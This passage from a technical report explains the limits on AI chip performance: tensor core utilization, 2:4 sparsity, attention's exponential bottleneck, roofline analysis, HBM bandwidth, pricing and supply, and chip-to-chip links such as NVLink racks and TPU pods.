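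NVIDIA also reduced the time that tensor cores spend waiting for data. The A100 can copy data directly from HBM to shared memory while the threads do other work. The H100 added a circuit that moves whole blocks of data and calculates their addresses, so one thread can start a large copy. On Blackwell, a single thread can also start a matrix multiplication, and the totals go to tensor memory instead of registers. These changes raise utilization, which can't exceed 100%. Since large matrix multiplications already reach 80 to 85% of the H100's and B200's peaks, less waiting could make them at most 1.25 times as fast.

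The size of matrix units is the only one of these sources that can keep growing, and it can grow only as fast as the supply of transistors. Designers can also give matrix units a larger share of the chip, but not indefinitely. The matrix unit took up about a quarter of the first TPU, and the memory that supplied it took up even more. Filling the whole chip with matrix units would have made it only about four times as fast and left no room for memory.

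### Skipping zeros

NVIDIA's tensor cores have supported 2:4 sparsity, which skips two of every four values, since the A100. Suppose four neighboring weights are 8, 1, −6 and 0, and the matching inputs are 2, 3, 1 and 5. The software keeps the two largest weights, 8 and −6, and stores a 2-bit position with each. The tensor core uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs, 2 and 1:

```
all four weights:    8×2 + 1×3 − 6×1 + 0×5  =  13
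two weights kept:    8×2       − 6×1        =  10
```

The tensor core does two multiplications instead of four, so it can process at most twice as many weights per tick. The storage savings are smaller because the positions of the two remaining weights must also be stored. With 8-bit weights and 2-bit positions, a group of four takes 2 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 20 bits, or 5 bits per weight instead of 8.

Storing the 8 and the −6 more precisely doesn't reduce the error from dropping the 1. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) therefore finds that a shorter format is the better choice whenever the chip has one. On random numbers from a bell curve, 2:4 sparsity with 8-bit values causes an error of 36%, while keeping every number as a 5-bit integer takes the same space and causes an error of 5.5%. Sparse 16-bit multiplication was also slower than dense FP8 on all three GPUs Qin tested.

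Sparsity is more useful when a chip already uses its shortest number format. Added to FP8, it made the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. For a complete model on an H100, it sped up prompt reading by 27% and text generation for a single user by 18%.

Models need extensive retraining before they can use sparsity. Qin measured accuracy on grade-school math problems with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In FP8, removing half the weights cut the score from 55% to 3%, but a version that Red Hat retrained on 13 billion tokens recovered fully. Blackwell's 4-bit version of sparsity is more restrictive because it has to keep or drop weights in neighboring pairs. After a billion tokens of retraining, a model in that format scored 13%, compared with 46% for the dense 4-bit model. Longer retraining might close the gap.

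Operators have made little use of sparsity so far. In 2026, vLLM and LLM Compressor, two of the most widely used open-source tools for running and compressing models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that sparse multiplication on a B200 approaches twice the dense speed only for large batches and can be slower than dense multiplication for small ones. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that training is harder to speed up because, in the backward pass, the zeros no longer line up with the groups the hardware expects.

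Removing fewer weights preserves more accuracy but gives a smaller speedup. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *SlideSparse* that 2:4 sparsity cut the reasoning accuracy of a Qwen3 model from 54% to 15%. They instead keep six of every eight weights, which preserves accuracy, and rearrange them into three overlapping groups that fit the 2:4 pattern. The tensor core then does six multiplications instead of eight, so speed can rise by at most a third, and they measured almost exactly that increase.

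Rubin's new sparsity hardware may be easier to use. ServeTheHome reports that its format is more general than NVIDIA's earlier 4-bit sparsity and works throughout the model. Qin's results don't cover this hardware. But the gain still can't exceed a factor of two as long as the pattern is two of every four values, and Rubin's data sheet lists a factor of 1.4.

### Work that doesn't fit a matrix unit

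Specialized circuits speed up only the work they were built for. In the BERT measurements by Ivanov and colleagues, operations other than matrix multiplication took 39% of the running time. Even an infinitely fast matrix unit would have made that program only 2.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.39). Designers could go further and build a single model into the circuit, but such a chip couldn't run the next model. Matrix units are a safer choice because nearly every kind of neural network multiplies matrices.

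Attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another, shows how the remaining work can become the bottleneck. It has three stages:

1. A matrix multiplication gives every pair of tokens a score for how relevant one is to the other.
2. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises a fixed number to the power of each score, then divides by the sum.
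3. Another matrix multiplication uses the shares to combine information from the tokens.

Tensor cores can only do the multiplications in stages 1 and 3. A separate, much smaller circuit computes the exponentials in stage 2. In a common configuration, tokens are compared using lists of 128 numbers, so each score takes 4 × 128 = 512 FLOP of matrix work and one exponential. Zadouri and colleagues calculate the time for a block of 128 by 128 scores on the B200, and the same formulas give the other rows:

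| GPU, 16-bit numbers | Matrix FLOP per tick | Exponentials per tick | Ticks for matrix work | Ticks for exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4,096 | 16 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 8,192 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B300 | 8,192 | 32 | 1,024 | 512 |

From the H100 to the B200, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the matrix work but did not speed up the exponentials. If the B200 ran the stages one after the other, its tensor cores would be idle half the time. The total time would fall from 3,072 to 2,048 ticks, so attention would be only 1.5 times as fast.

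Software can hide much of this delay. FlashAttention-4 works on two blocks at once, so the tensor cores multiply for one while the chip computes exponentials for the other. It also computes some exponentials on the GPU's ordinary multiply-add circuits. To find 2^3.3, for example, it splits the number into 2³ × 2^0.3, writes the 3 directly into the exponent bits of the result, and approximates 2^0.3 with a few multiplications and additions. With these and other changes, it reached 71% of the B200's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) moves all of the main exponentials to ordinary circuits. Eliminating the tensor cores' remaining idle time in this version would raise throughput by only about 3.7%.

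Lower precision brings the problem back, because it speeds up the matrix work but not necessarily the exponentials. On the B300, 8-bit inputs cut the matrix work in the table to 512 ticks, the same as the exponentials. NVIDIA reports that doubling the exponential rate made the forward pass of attention about 35% faster in FP8, with no increase in the tensor cores' FP8 rate. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports the same bottleneck at 4 bits and finds that a shortage of tensor memory also limits how much of the work can overlap.

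Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as the original Blackwell, but 32-bit ones only twice as fast, no faster than Blackwell Ultra. It can also halve both the exponentials and the multiplications in stage 3 by keeping only two of every four scores before softmax. Qin tested a similar method on earlier GPUs, where selecting the scores took so long that the multiplication ran at about half its dense speed. Rubin selects them in hardware, which should remove most of that delay. The effect on accuracy is less certain. In Qin's tests, keeping two of every four scores sometimes made a model better at finding information in long texts than lower precision did, but it never made the model significantly better at math.

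## Memory bandwidth and the limit it sets

A matrix unit can't multiply faster than numbers reach it. Whether that slows a chip down depends on how much arithmetic the program does on the data it fetches.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Suppose a program does W FLOP and moves Q bytes. The arithmetic takes at least W ÷ peak speed, and moving the data takes at least Q ÷ bandwidth. A chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the running time:

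time = the larger of (W ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (Q ÷ bandwidth)

Dividing W by this time gives the speed, and W ÷ Q is the intensity:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline model, which *RooflineBench* (2026) credits to Williams and colleagues (2009). On a graph, attainable speed rises with intensity and then goes flat at the chip's peak, like a sloping roof that levels off. The corner, or ridge point, is the intensity at which both limits are equal. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates

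989.5 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes/s = 295 FLOP per byte.

| FLOP per byte | Attainable teraFLOP/s on an H100 | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 33.5 | 3% |
| 100 | 335 | 34% |
| 295 or more | 989 | 100% |

Multiplying two large matrices has a high intensity. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP, and the chip moves 3n² numbers for the two inputs and the result. At two bytes per number, the intensity is 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 if the chip reads each input only once. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, that is about 1,365 FLOP per byte, well above the ridge point. Training and prompt reading consist mostly of such multiplications.

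Generating text for one user has an intensity of only 1 FLOP per byte, because the chip does two FLOP with each two-byte weight it reads. Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured the effect in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) by running two language models of similar size on an Intel processor. GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole passage at once, although both did about the same number of FLOP.

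### Token rates for one user

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. An H100 has to read all of it for each token, so for a single user it can generate at most

3.35 trillion ÷ 16 billion = 209 tokens per second.

The arithmetic alone would allow about 62,000. Halving the length of the weights would double the memory limit:

| Bits per weight | Gigabytes read per token | H100, tokens per second | Rubin, tokens per second |
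|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 209 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 8 | 419 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 4 | 838 | 4,800 |
| 4.5 (NVFP4 with scale factors) | 4.5 | 744 | 4,267 |

The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, but 4-bit weights still raise its limit because they reduce memory traffic. The limit is 23 times higher for a Rubin with 4-bit weights than for an H100 with 16-bit weights. Shorter weights account for a factor of 4 and higher bandwidth for a factor of 5.7.

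These limits count only the weights. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares measured speeds with a slightly stricter limit, which also counts the stored context that the chip must read for each token. This context matters little for one user with a short conversation but a lot for many users with long ones.

### Serving many users at once

Serving several users with each read of the weights raises the arithmetic intensity. With 16-bit weights and b users, the chip does b FLOP per byte of weights it reads. If nothing else used memory bandwidth, an H100 could serve 32 users at 209 tokens per second each (about 6,700 in total), and would need 295 users to keep its matrix units fully busy.

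*PAPI* (2025) tests this on NVIDIA's A100, whose ridge point is 161 FLOP per byte. It uses speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses together. With eight guesses per user, 16 users supply 128 tokens each time the chip reads the weights, and 32 users supply 256. As the roofline model predicts, memory still limited the layers that multiply by weights at 16 users, and arithmetic limited them above 32. Memory limited attention at every number of users.

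Attention behaves differently because it uses each user's own data. To compare a new token with the earlier ones, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. Engineers call this store the KV cache. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, each layer has eight pairs of lists, and each list is 128 numbers long:

2 × 32 layers × 8 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

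A user with 4,000 tokens of context therefore needs 0.52 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it for every new token. Another user can't share it, unless both conversations begin with the same text. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, the limits become:

| Users | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Total if there were no stored context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
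| 1 | 16.5 | 203 | 203 | 209 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 166 | 1,327 | 1,675 |
| 32 | 32.8 | 102 | 3,271 | 6,700 |
| 122 | 80.0 | 42 | 5,111 | 25,500 |

At 122 users, the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory are full, but its arithmetic circuits are running at only about 9% of their peak. More memory capacity would not help much, because reading the users' context alone limits total output to about 6,400 tokens per second, however many users there are. With 32,000 tokens of context each, only 15 users fit in memory, and total output falls to about 640 tokens per second.

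Model designers can make the stored context smaller. According to Singh, DeepSeek-V2 compresses keys and values to about 69,000 bytes per token, roughly a fifth of what Llama 3 70B stores. Lower precision also helps, but the speedup depends on how much of the memory traffic is context. For Llama 3 70B serving one user on B200 GPUs, Singh calculates that cutting the stored keys and values from 16 bits to 2 would make decode 1.25 times as fast at 128,000 tokens and 1.91 times as fast at 512,000. But simple quantization methods lose accuracy quickly below 4 bits. Even at 2 bits, Llama 3 70B's attention would do 64 FLOP per byte, less than a quarter of the H100's ridge point, so memory bandwidth would still limit decode with long contexts.

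### How high-bandwidth memory is built

HBM is made of DRAM, like a computer's main memory, but its chips are connected differently. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks several thin DRAM chips, or dies, on a base die and links them with through-silicon vias, wires that run vertically through the silicon. The stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, and connects to it through thousands of microscopic solder bumps, as Embedded Design Blog's *High Bandwidth Memory 4 (HBM4)* (2026) describes.

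The fine wiring allows a much wider connection than a circuit board does:

bandwidth = stacks × data pins per stack × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

Ma and Patterson compare a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, with a DDR5 module, the kind of memory found in servers. Both run at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin. The module has 64 data pins and delivers 51 gigabytes per second, while the stack has 2,048 and delivers 1,638, so the 32-fold difference in bandwidth comes entirely from the number of data pins.

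Short wires also use less energy. The DDR5 module draws about 12 watts and the HBM4 stack about 40, which works out to 29 picojoules per bit for DDR5 and 3 for HBM4. Matching Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second with DDR5 would take 375 modules and about 4,500 watts for a single GPU.

Moving memory into the package gives a one-time gain, since later chips already have it there. GPUs gained less than a factor of 32 because the graphics memory they used before was already faster than server modules. Later improvements came from the other terms in the formula, which designers can raise again.

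### Bandwidth and capacity by generation

The maximum figures for one stack, from Ma and Patterson, are:

| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Gigabytes per second | Dies | Capacity (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
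| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year. Faster pins contributed a factor of 8 and the wider interface a factor of 2. Capacity also rose 16-fold, with taller stacks and denser dies each contributing a factor of 4. Adding dies to a stack raises its capacity but not its bandwidth, because the number of pins at the bottom stays the same.

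GPUs improved faster than individual stacks because designers also added more of them:

| Chip | Stacks | Capacity (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, 2022 | 5 | 80 | 3.35 |
| AMD MI300X, 2023 | 8 | 192 | 5.3 |
| NVIDIA B200, 2024 | 8 | 192 | 8.0 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 2026 | 8 | 288 | 19.2 |

Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's memory bandwidth. More memory stacks account for a factor of 1.6, a wider interface for 2 and faster pins for about 1.8. In the autumn of 2026, NVIDIA lowered Rubin's published bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second without changing its arithmetic speed, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. At the lower bandwidth, each pin carries about 9.4 gigabits per second instead of 10.7.

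### The memory wall

William Wulf and Sally McKee warned in 1995 that processors were improving faster than memory and that programs would eventually hit a "memory wall", beyond which a faster processor no longer helps. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware tripled every two years while DRAM bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6. Newer comparisons show a smaller and less regular gap:

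| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in bandwidth | Compute growth ÷ bandwidth growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hardware over 20 years | 60,000× | 100× | 600 |
| NVIDIA GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic, 2012–2022 | 80× | 17× | 4.7 |
| A100 to B200, 16-bit | 7× | 4× | 1.8 |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 4.0× | 5.7× | 0.7 |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | 8.8× | 5.7× | 1.5 |

The first row comes from Gholami and colleagues, the second from Ma and Patterson, and the third from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The last two use NVIDIA's published figures.

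Part of the 20-year gap probably comes from one-time gains in arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues attribute a more than tenfold increase in computing speed to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which only halves memory traffic. Matrix units would explain much of the difference, because they speed up arithmetic without bringing in more data.

From the H100 to Rubin, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth narrowed for 16-bit arithmetic but widened for shorter formats. One measure of this gap is the number of tokens that must share each reading of the weights to keep the matrix units busy. On the H100 it is about 295 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the bits doubles both the arithmetic speed and the number of weights that arrive per second. On Rubin it is about 208 in 16-bit arithmetic and 456 in both 8-bit and 4-bit.

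### Chip edge, power and heat

HBM stacks sit beside the processor, so their wires have to cross its edge. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a typical layout with two processor dies, each with two stacks along each long edge, for eight in total. Doubling a die's width and height would give it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory. Smaller transistors let a die do more arithmetic without lengthening its edge.

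One way around this limit is to fit more wires into each millimeter of edge, as HBM4 does, but the extra connections make the memory dies larger. *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, estimated that HBM4 would start at a price premium of more than 30%, compared with about 20% for HBM3E.

They can also put more processor dies in the package, which adds edge but uses more silicon and splits the memory. Each of the B200's two dies connects directly to only half of the memory stacks, at 4 terabytes per second. In Singh's model, software that keeps a user's context entirely in one die's memory can read it at only that speed, while spreading it across both gives the full 8 terabytes per second. Stacking memory on top of the processor would avoid the need for more edge but make both harder to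 cool.

Power is a more general limit, because every bit that moves uses energy. At the 3 picojoules per bit implied by Ma and Patterson's figures, Rubin's memory at full speed uses

19.2 × 10^12 bytes/s × 8 bits × 3.05 × 10^−12 joules = about 470 watts.

Lee and Bruck's higher energy figures for HBM reads give 600 to 1,080 watts. Memory therefore already uses a substantial share of the 2,500 watts per GPU in NVIDIA's site plan. Ten times the bandwidth at the same energy per bit would need at least 4,700 watts.

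So far, better efficiency has offset most of the extra power that higher bandwidth would otherwise need. Siemens (2026) reports that HBM3E delivers 2.5 times as much bandwidth per watt as HBM2E. Bandwidth per stack rose by a factor of 2.7, so power per stack at full speed rose by only about 9%. For bandwidth to keep growing without a similar increase in power, each new generation has to lower the energy per bit by nearly as much as it raises the speed.

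Tall stacks are also hard to cool. Heat from the lower dies has to pass through the ones above them, and DRAM leaks charge faster when it is hot, so the chip has to rewrite its contents more often. Getting power into the stack is a related problem. According to Siemens, HBM3E has six times as many vertical power connections as before, which cut the voltage lost on the way by 75%.

### Slower DRAM scaling

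DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, or by 26% to 59% a year. Ma and Patterson report that quadrupling the capacity of 2014's 8-gigabit dies will take more than ten years, which is growth of less than 15% a year. A memory cell is harder to shrink than a transistor in a processor because it has to hold enough charge to distinguish a 1 from a 0.

Slow DRAM scaling mostly limits capacity, but capacity also affects speed because it determines how many users can share each read of the weights. As the capacity of each die grows more slowly, manufacturers have to stack more dies to get the same increase. An HBM4 stack can have up to 16 dies, which together hold 64 gigabytes. Reaching 256 gigabytes with the same dies would take a stack of 64 dies, which would use four times as much silicon and produce much more heat to remove.

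### Price and supply in 2026

HBM needs much more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM because of its larger dies and the losses in stacking. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will use 22% of the industry's DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits. A wafer of ordinary DRAM therefore yields almost three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. By the end of 2027, TrendForce expects HBM to use 30% of the wafers and supply 13% of the bits.

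*TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a forecast that the average price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027. HBM4 costs at least $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 and should cost $3 to $5.50 in 2027. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of memory in one Rubin GPU would go from at least $4,700 to between $6,900 and $12,700, with no increase in bandwidth.

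New memory supply will take time. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that buyers are signing three- to five-year contracts. Sean reports that by the end of 2027, Samsung and SK hynix should have about 42% more capacity for making the vertical connections in HBM stacks, while capacity for joining memory and processors in one package should grow by 83%, which would make memory the tighter constraint. According to 许 in *高盛存储专家会*, a TrendForce analyst expects no effective increase in DRAM capacity before 2028 because manufacturers lack clean-room space and equipment.

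The shortage is already changing chip designs. In June 2026, TrendForce expected Rubin Ultra, NVIDIA's next GPU, to have 384 gigabytes of memory. By August, NVIDIA was testing versions with as little as 192, less than Rubin has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. One option is to use stacks of eight dies instead of 12, which reduces capacity by a third but leaves bandwidth unchanged. Each gigabyte costs 5 to 10% more because the cost of the base die is spread over fewer gigabytes, but the whole stack costs 27 to 30% less, and so does each unit of bandwidth.

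A simplified example shows why this can be a good trade when DRAM is scarce. Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes, each user's context takes 1 gigabyte, and the operator fills the rest of the memory with users. Both GPUs have Rubin's bandwidth:

| | 12 dies per stack | 8 dies per stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 288 gigabytes | 192 gigabytes |
| Users | 218 | 122 |
| Time to read all of the memory | 15 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
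| Total tokens per second | 14,500 | 12,200 |

The GPU with shorter memory stacks generates 16% fewer tokens per second than the one with taller stacks. But three GPUs with shorter stacks use as many DRAM dies as two with taller stacks, and together they generate 26% more tokens per second than those two. The operator has to buy and power a third processor to get that gain, so using shorter stacks makes sense only while memory is scarcer than processors.

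### Which bandwidth gains can recur

Faster pins are the most repeatable source of bandwidth gains. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) puts the planned speed for Rubin Ultra with HBM4E memory at 14 to 16 gigabits per second per pin. That is 1.5 to 1.7 times Rubin's speed and would give each stack up to about 4 terabytes per second. If HBM4E isn't ready in time, faster HBM4 would reach only 11 to 12 gigabits per second per pin. Each increase in pin speed makes signals harder to send reliably, and it increases power use unless the energy per bit falls.

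Designers can widen the interface or add stacks again, but less often. The number of pins per stack has doubled once in 13 years, and the number of stacks on NVIDIA's GPUs doubled from four on the V100 to eight on Blackwell, where it has remained. The wider interface and added stacks together multiplied bandwidth by 3.2 from the H100 to Rubin. Faster pins alone would have raised it by about 16% a year instead of 55%. A forecast that extends the 55% rate therefore assumes that designers will keep finding room for more wires and stacks every few years.

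Shorter weights can also reduce memory traffic, but going from 4-bit to 1-bit MX weights would cut it by at most a factor of 3.4. At the long-run growth rate of 24% a year in bandwidth per HBM stack, that equals about six years of progress.

Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. For ordinary DDR4 memory, it fell 55% between 2022 and 2025. New factories may lower 2027 prices, but HBM was getting more expensive before the 2026 shortage, which Ma and Patterson attribute to the difficulty of making taller stacks of denser dies. If HBM bandwidth keeps getting more expensive, faster memory will still shorten the wait for each token, but operators will have to find other ways to lower the cost of generating it.

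## Links between chips

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so storing them takes at least six Rubin GPUs. Training takes more memory per weight. Adam, a common training method, requires 10 bytes per weight, two for the weight itself and eight for running averages based on its gradients. At that rate, a TPU v5p with 96 gigabytes of memory could train a model of only about 9 billion weights, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*. A single chip would also be too slow. Training Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one TPU v5p more than 400 years at its peak speed.

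### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every chip has a copy of the model and processes different text. After each training step, the chips add up their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. Each chip receives about two numbers per weight per step, almost regardless of how many chips are used.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips. Each chip then has only part of the result, so the chips have to exchange activations after every one or two multiplications, which requires the fastest links.

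Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass activations from one to the next. The messages are small, but later chips have to wait for earlier ones. If a batch passes through N chips in m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m) of the time. With eight chips, the idle share is 47% for eight pieces and 10% for 64. Newer schedules fill most of this idle time by postponing part of the backward pass.

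Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts and the results travel back, so each mixture-of-experts layer requires two exchanges.

Developers usually combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a model trained on 4,096 GPUs. Its developers made 64 copies of the model, divided each copy's layers into eight groups, and split the matrices in each group across eight GPUs.

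### Multiplying a split matrix

Two chips can share the two-by-two multiplication from the start of this report. Chip A takes the first column of the left matrix and the first row of the right one, and chip B takes the rest:

```
chip A:     1×5  1×6      5   6
            3×5  3×6  =  15  18

chip B:     2×7  2×8     14  16
            4×7  4×8  =  28  32

sum:                     19  22
                         43  50
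```

Neither chip has a finished entry until they exchange their results and add them.

Suppose eight B200 GPUs multiply the activations of 4,096 tokens, each a list of 65,536 numbers, by a weight matrix with 65,536 rows and 16,384 columns. That takes 8.8 trillion FLOP, or 1.1 trillion per GPU. Each GPU needs 0.49 milliseconds for the arithmetic at the B200's 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s.

The result takes up 134 megabytes. Each GPU first collects the other seven GPUs' partial totals for one-eighth of the result and adds them to its own. It then collects the seven finished eighths from the others. In total it receives 1.75 times the size of the result, or 235 megabytes:

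| Link | Gigabytes per second | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Exchange (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs | 900 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Ethernet between servers | 50 | 0.49 | 4.7 |

With the fast link, software can keep the GPUs busy with other arithmetic during the exchange, but with the slow link they would be idle about 90% of the time. A single GPU could do the whole multiplication in 3.9 milliseconds, which is faster than splitting it across GPUs over the slow link.

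Splitting a model's matrices across more GPUs reduces the arithmetic each GPU does, but not the data it has to exchange with the others. Over NVLink, the arithmetic and the exchange take the same time at about 14 GPUs, and beyond that the exchange takes longer. How To Scale Your Model puts the limit of this method, called tensor parallelism, at a similar 8 to 16 chips for most models on the TPU v5p. Wider matrices raise the limit, but a larger batch doesn't, because the arithmetic time and the exchange time both grow with the number of tokens.

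A larger batch helps data parallelism because the chips exchange the same volume of gradients however many tokens they process. Each TPU v5p needs at least 850 tokens per step to keep its arithmetic circuits busy during the exchange, or about 7.6 million tokens across 8,960 chips. Adding tensor parallelism lowers the minimum to about 100 tokens per chip.

### NVLink from 2016 to 2026

NVIDIA introduced NVLink with the P100 GPU. The figures for the first five generations come from Alpha One Index's *AI Networking & Interconnect Specifications*, and the total for the sixth comes from NVIDIA. These figures count traffic in both directions, so a B200 can send 900 gigabytes per second while receiving another 900.

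| GPU | Year | Links per GPU | Gigabytes per second per link | Gigabytes per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| V100 | 2017 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| H100 | 2022 | 18 | 50 | 900 |
| B200 | 2024 | 18 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 2026 | | | 3,600 |

Link speed per GPU rose by a factor of 22.5 in ten years, or about 37% a year. Each link is a bundle of wires, and NVIDIA has put fewer wires in newer links, so the speed of each wire has grown more than the speed of each link. The B200 has the same number of links as the H100, and its doubled link speed came entirely from faster signaling.

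Faster links between chips have been a repeatable source of growth so far, but they haven't kept up with low-precision arithmetic. From the H100 to Rubin, NVLink became four times as fast, which matches the growth in 16-bit arithmetic but is less than half the growth in 8-bit arithmetic.

### From 8 GPUs to 72

For years, NVLink connected only the GPUs inside one server, usually eight. Traffic between servers used InfiniBand or Ethernet, which are much slower. With the GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA extended NVLink to a whole rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, connected through nine trays of switches. For exchanges among more than eight GPUs, the bandwidth available to each GPU rose 18-fold in a single generation, from 50 to 900 gigabytes per second. Rubin then doubled NVLink's speed but kept the group at 72 GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture*.

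SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* measured in May 2026 how much the larger group helps. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that needs about 120 exchanges for each pass through its layers. Both systems used Blackwell GPUs and 4-bit weights:

| Tokens per second for each user | Rack of 72, tokens per second per GPU | Servers of 8, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
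| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The rack did best in the middle of the range, where it could spread the experts over 32 GPUs without using the slow network. At the slowest and fastest settings tested, both systems spread the experts over at most eight GPUs, so the larger group gave little or no benefit. Some of the 15% advantage in the first row probably comes from the chips, since the version in the rack draws more power and has an 11% higher peak speed. Rack GPUs cost 13% more per hour, which reduces the largest gain from 4.39 times to 3.87 times when measured per dollar.

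Training also benefits from rack-scale links. According to Nebius' *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, NVIDIA's optimized software for tensor parallelism requires all the GPUs in a group to share NVLink, so groups on Hopper servers were limited to eight GPUs.

Larger groups of linked GPUs are coming. In 2026 NVIDIA showed a rack design with up to 576 GPUs, in which a circuit board replaces two miles of copper cable. Andy Sun's comparison of NVIDIA's systems lists 72 blades with eight GPU dies each, so the 576 are dies rather than packages. The increase over a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs is therefore fourfold rather than eightfold, because that rack already has 144 dies.

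Linking all the GPUs in a rack provides a one-time gain for any data exchange that now fits inside the rack. Linking 576 GPUs wouldn't further speed up an exchange among 32, although it could help future models with more experts.

### Google's TPU pods

Google connected thousands of chips much earlier by linking each chip to only a few others. TechInsights' *TPUv4 Interconnect Cuts Cost, Power* describes a 2020 system of 4,096 TPUs, which Google calls a pod. The chips form a 3D torus, a grid whose opposite sides connect, so each chip has six neighbors. Copper wires connect the 64 chips in a rack, and optical fibers connect the racks. Optical circuit switches steer light from one fiber to another without reading the data. The pod grew to 8,960 chips with the TPU v5p and to 9,600 with the TPU 8t in 2026, which ServeTheHome covered at Hot Chips.

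A torus needs no switch between neighboring chips, but data for a distant chip has to pass through others. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps, because data can go either way around each loop. Long routes matter little when chips pass gradients around a ring, but they matter more in mixture-of-experts models, where data may have to reach experts anywhere in the pod. For the TPU 8i, its 2026 chip for running models, Google replaced the torus with a layout that connects small groups more directly. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that this cuts the longest route among 1,024 chips from 16 steps to seven.

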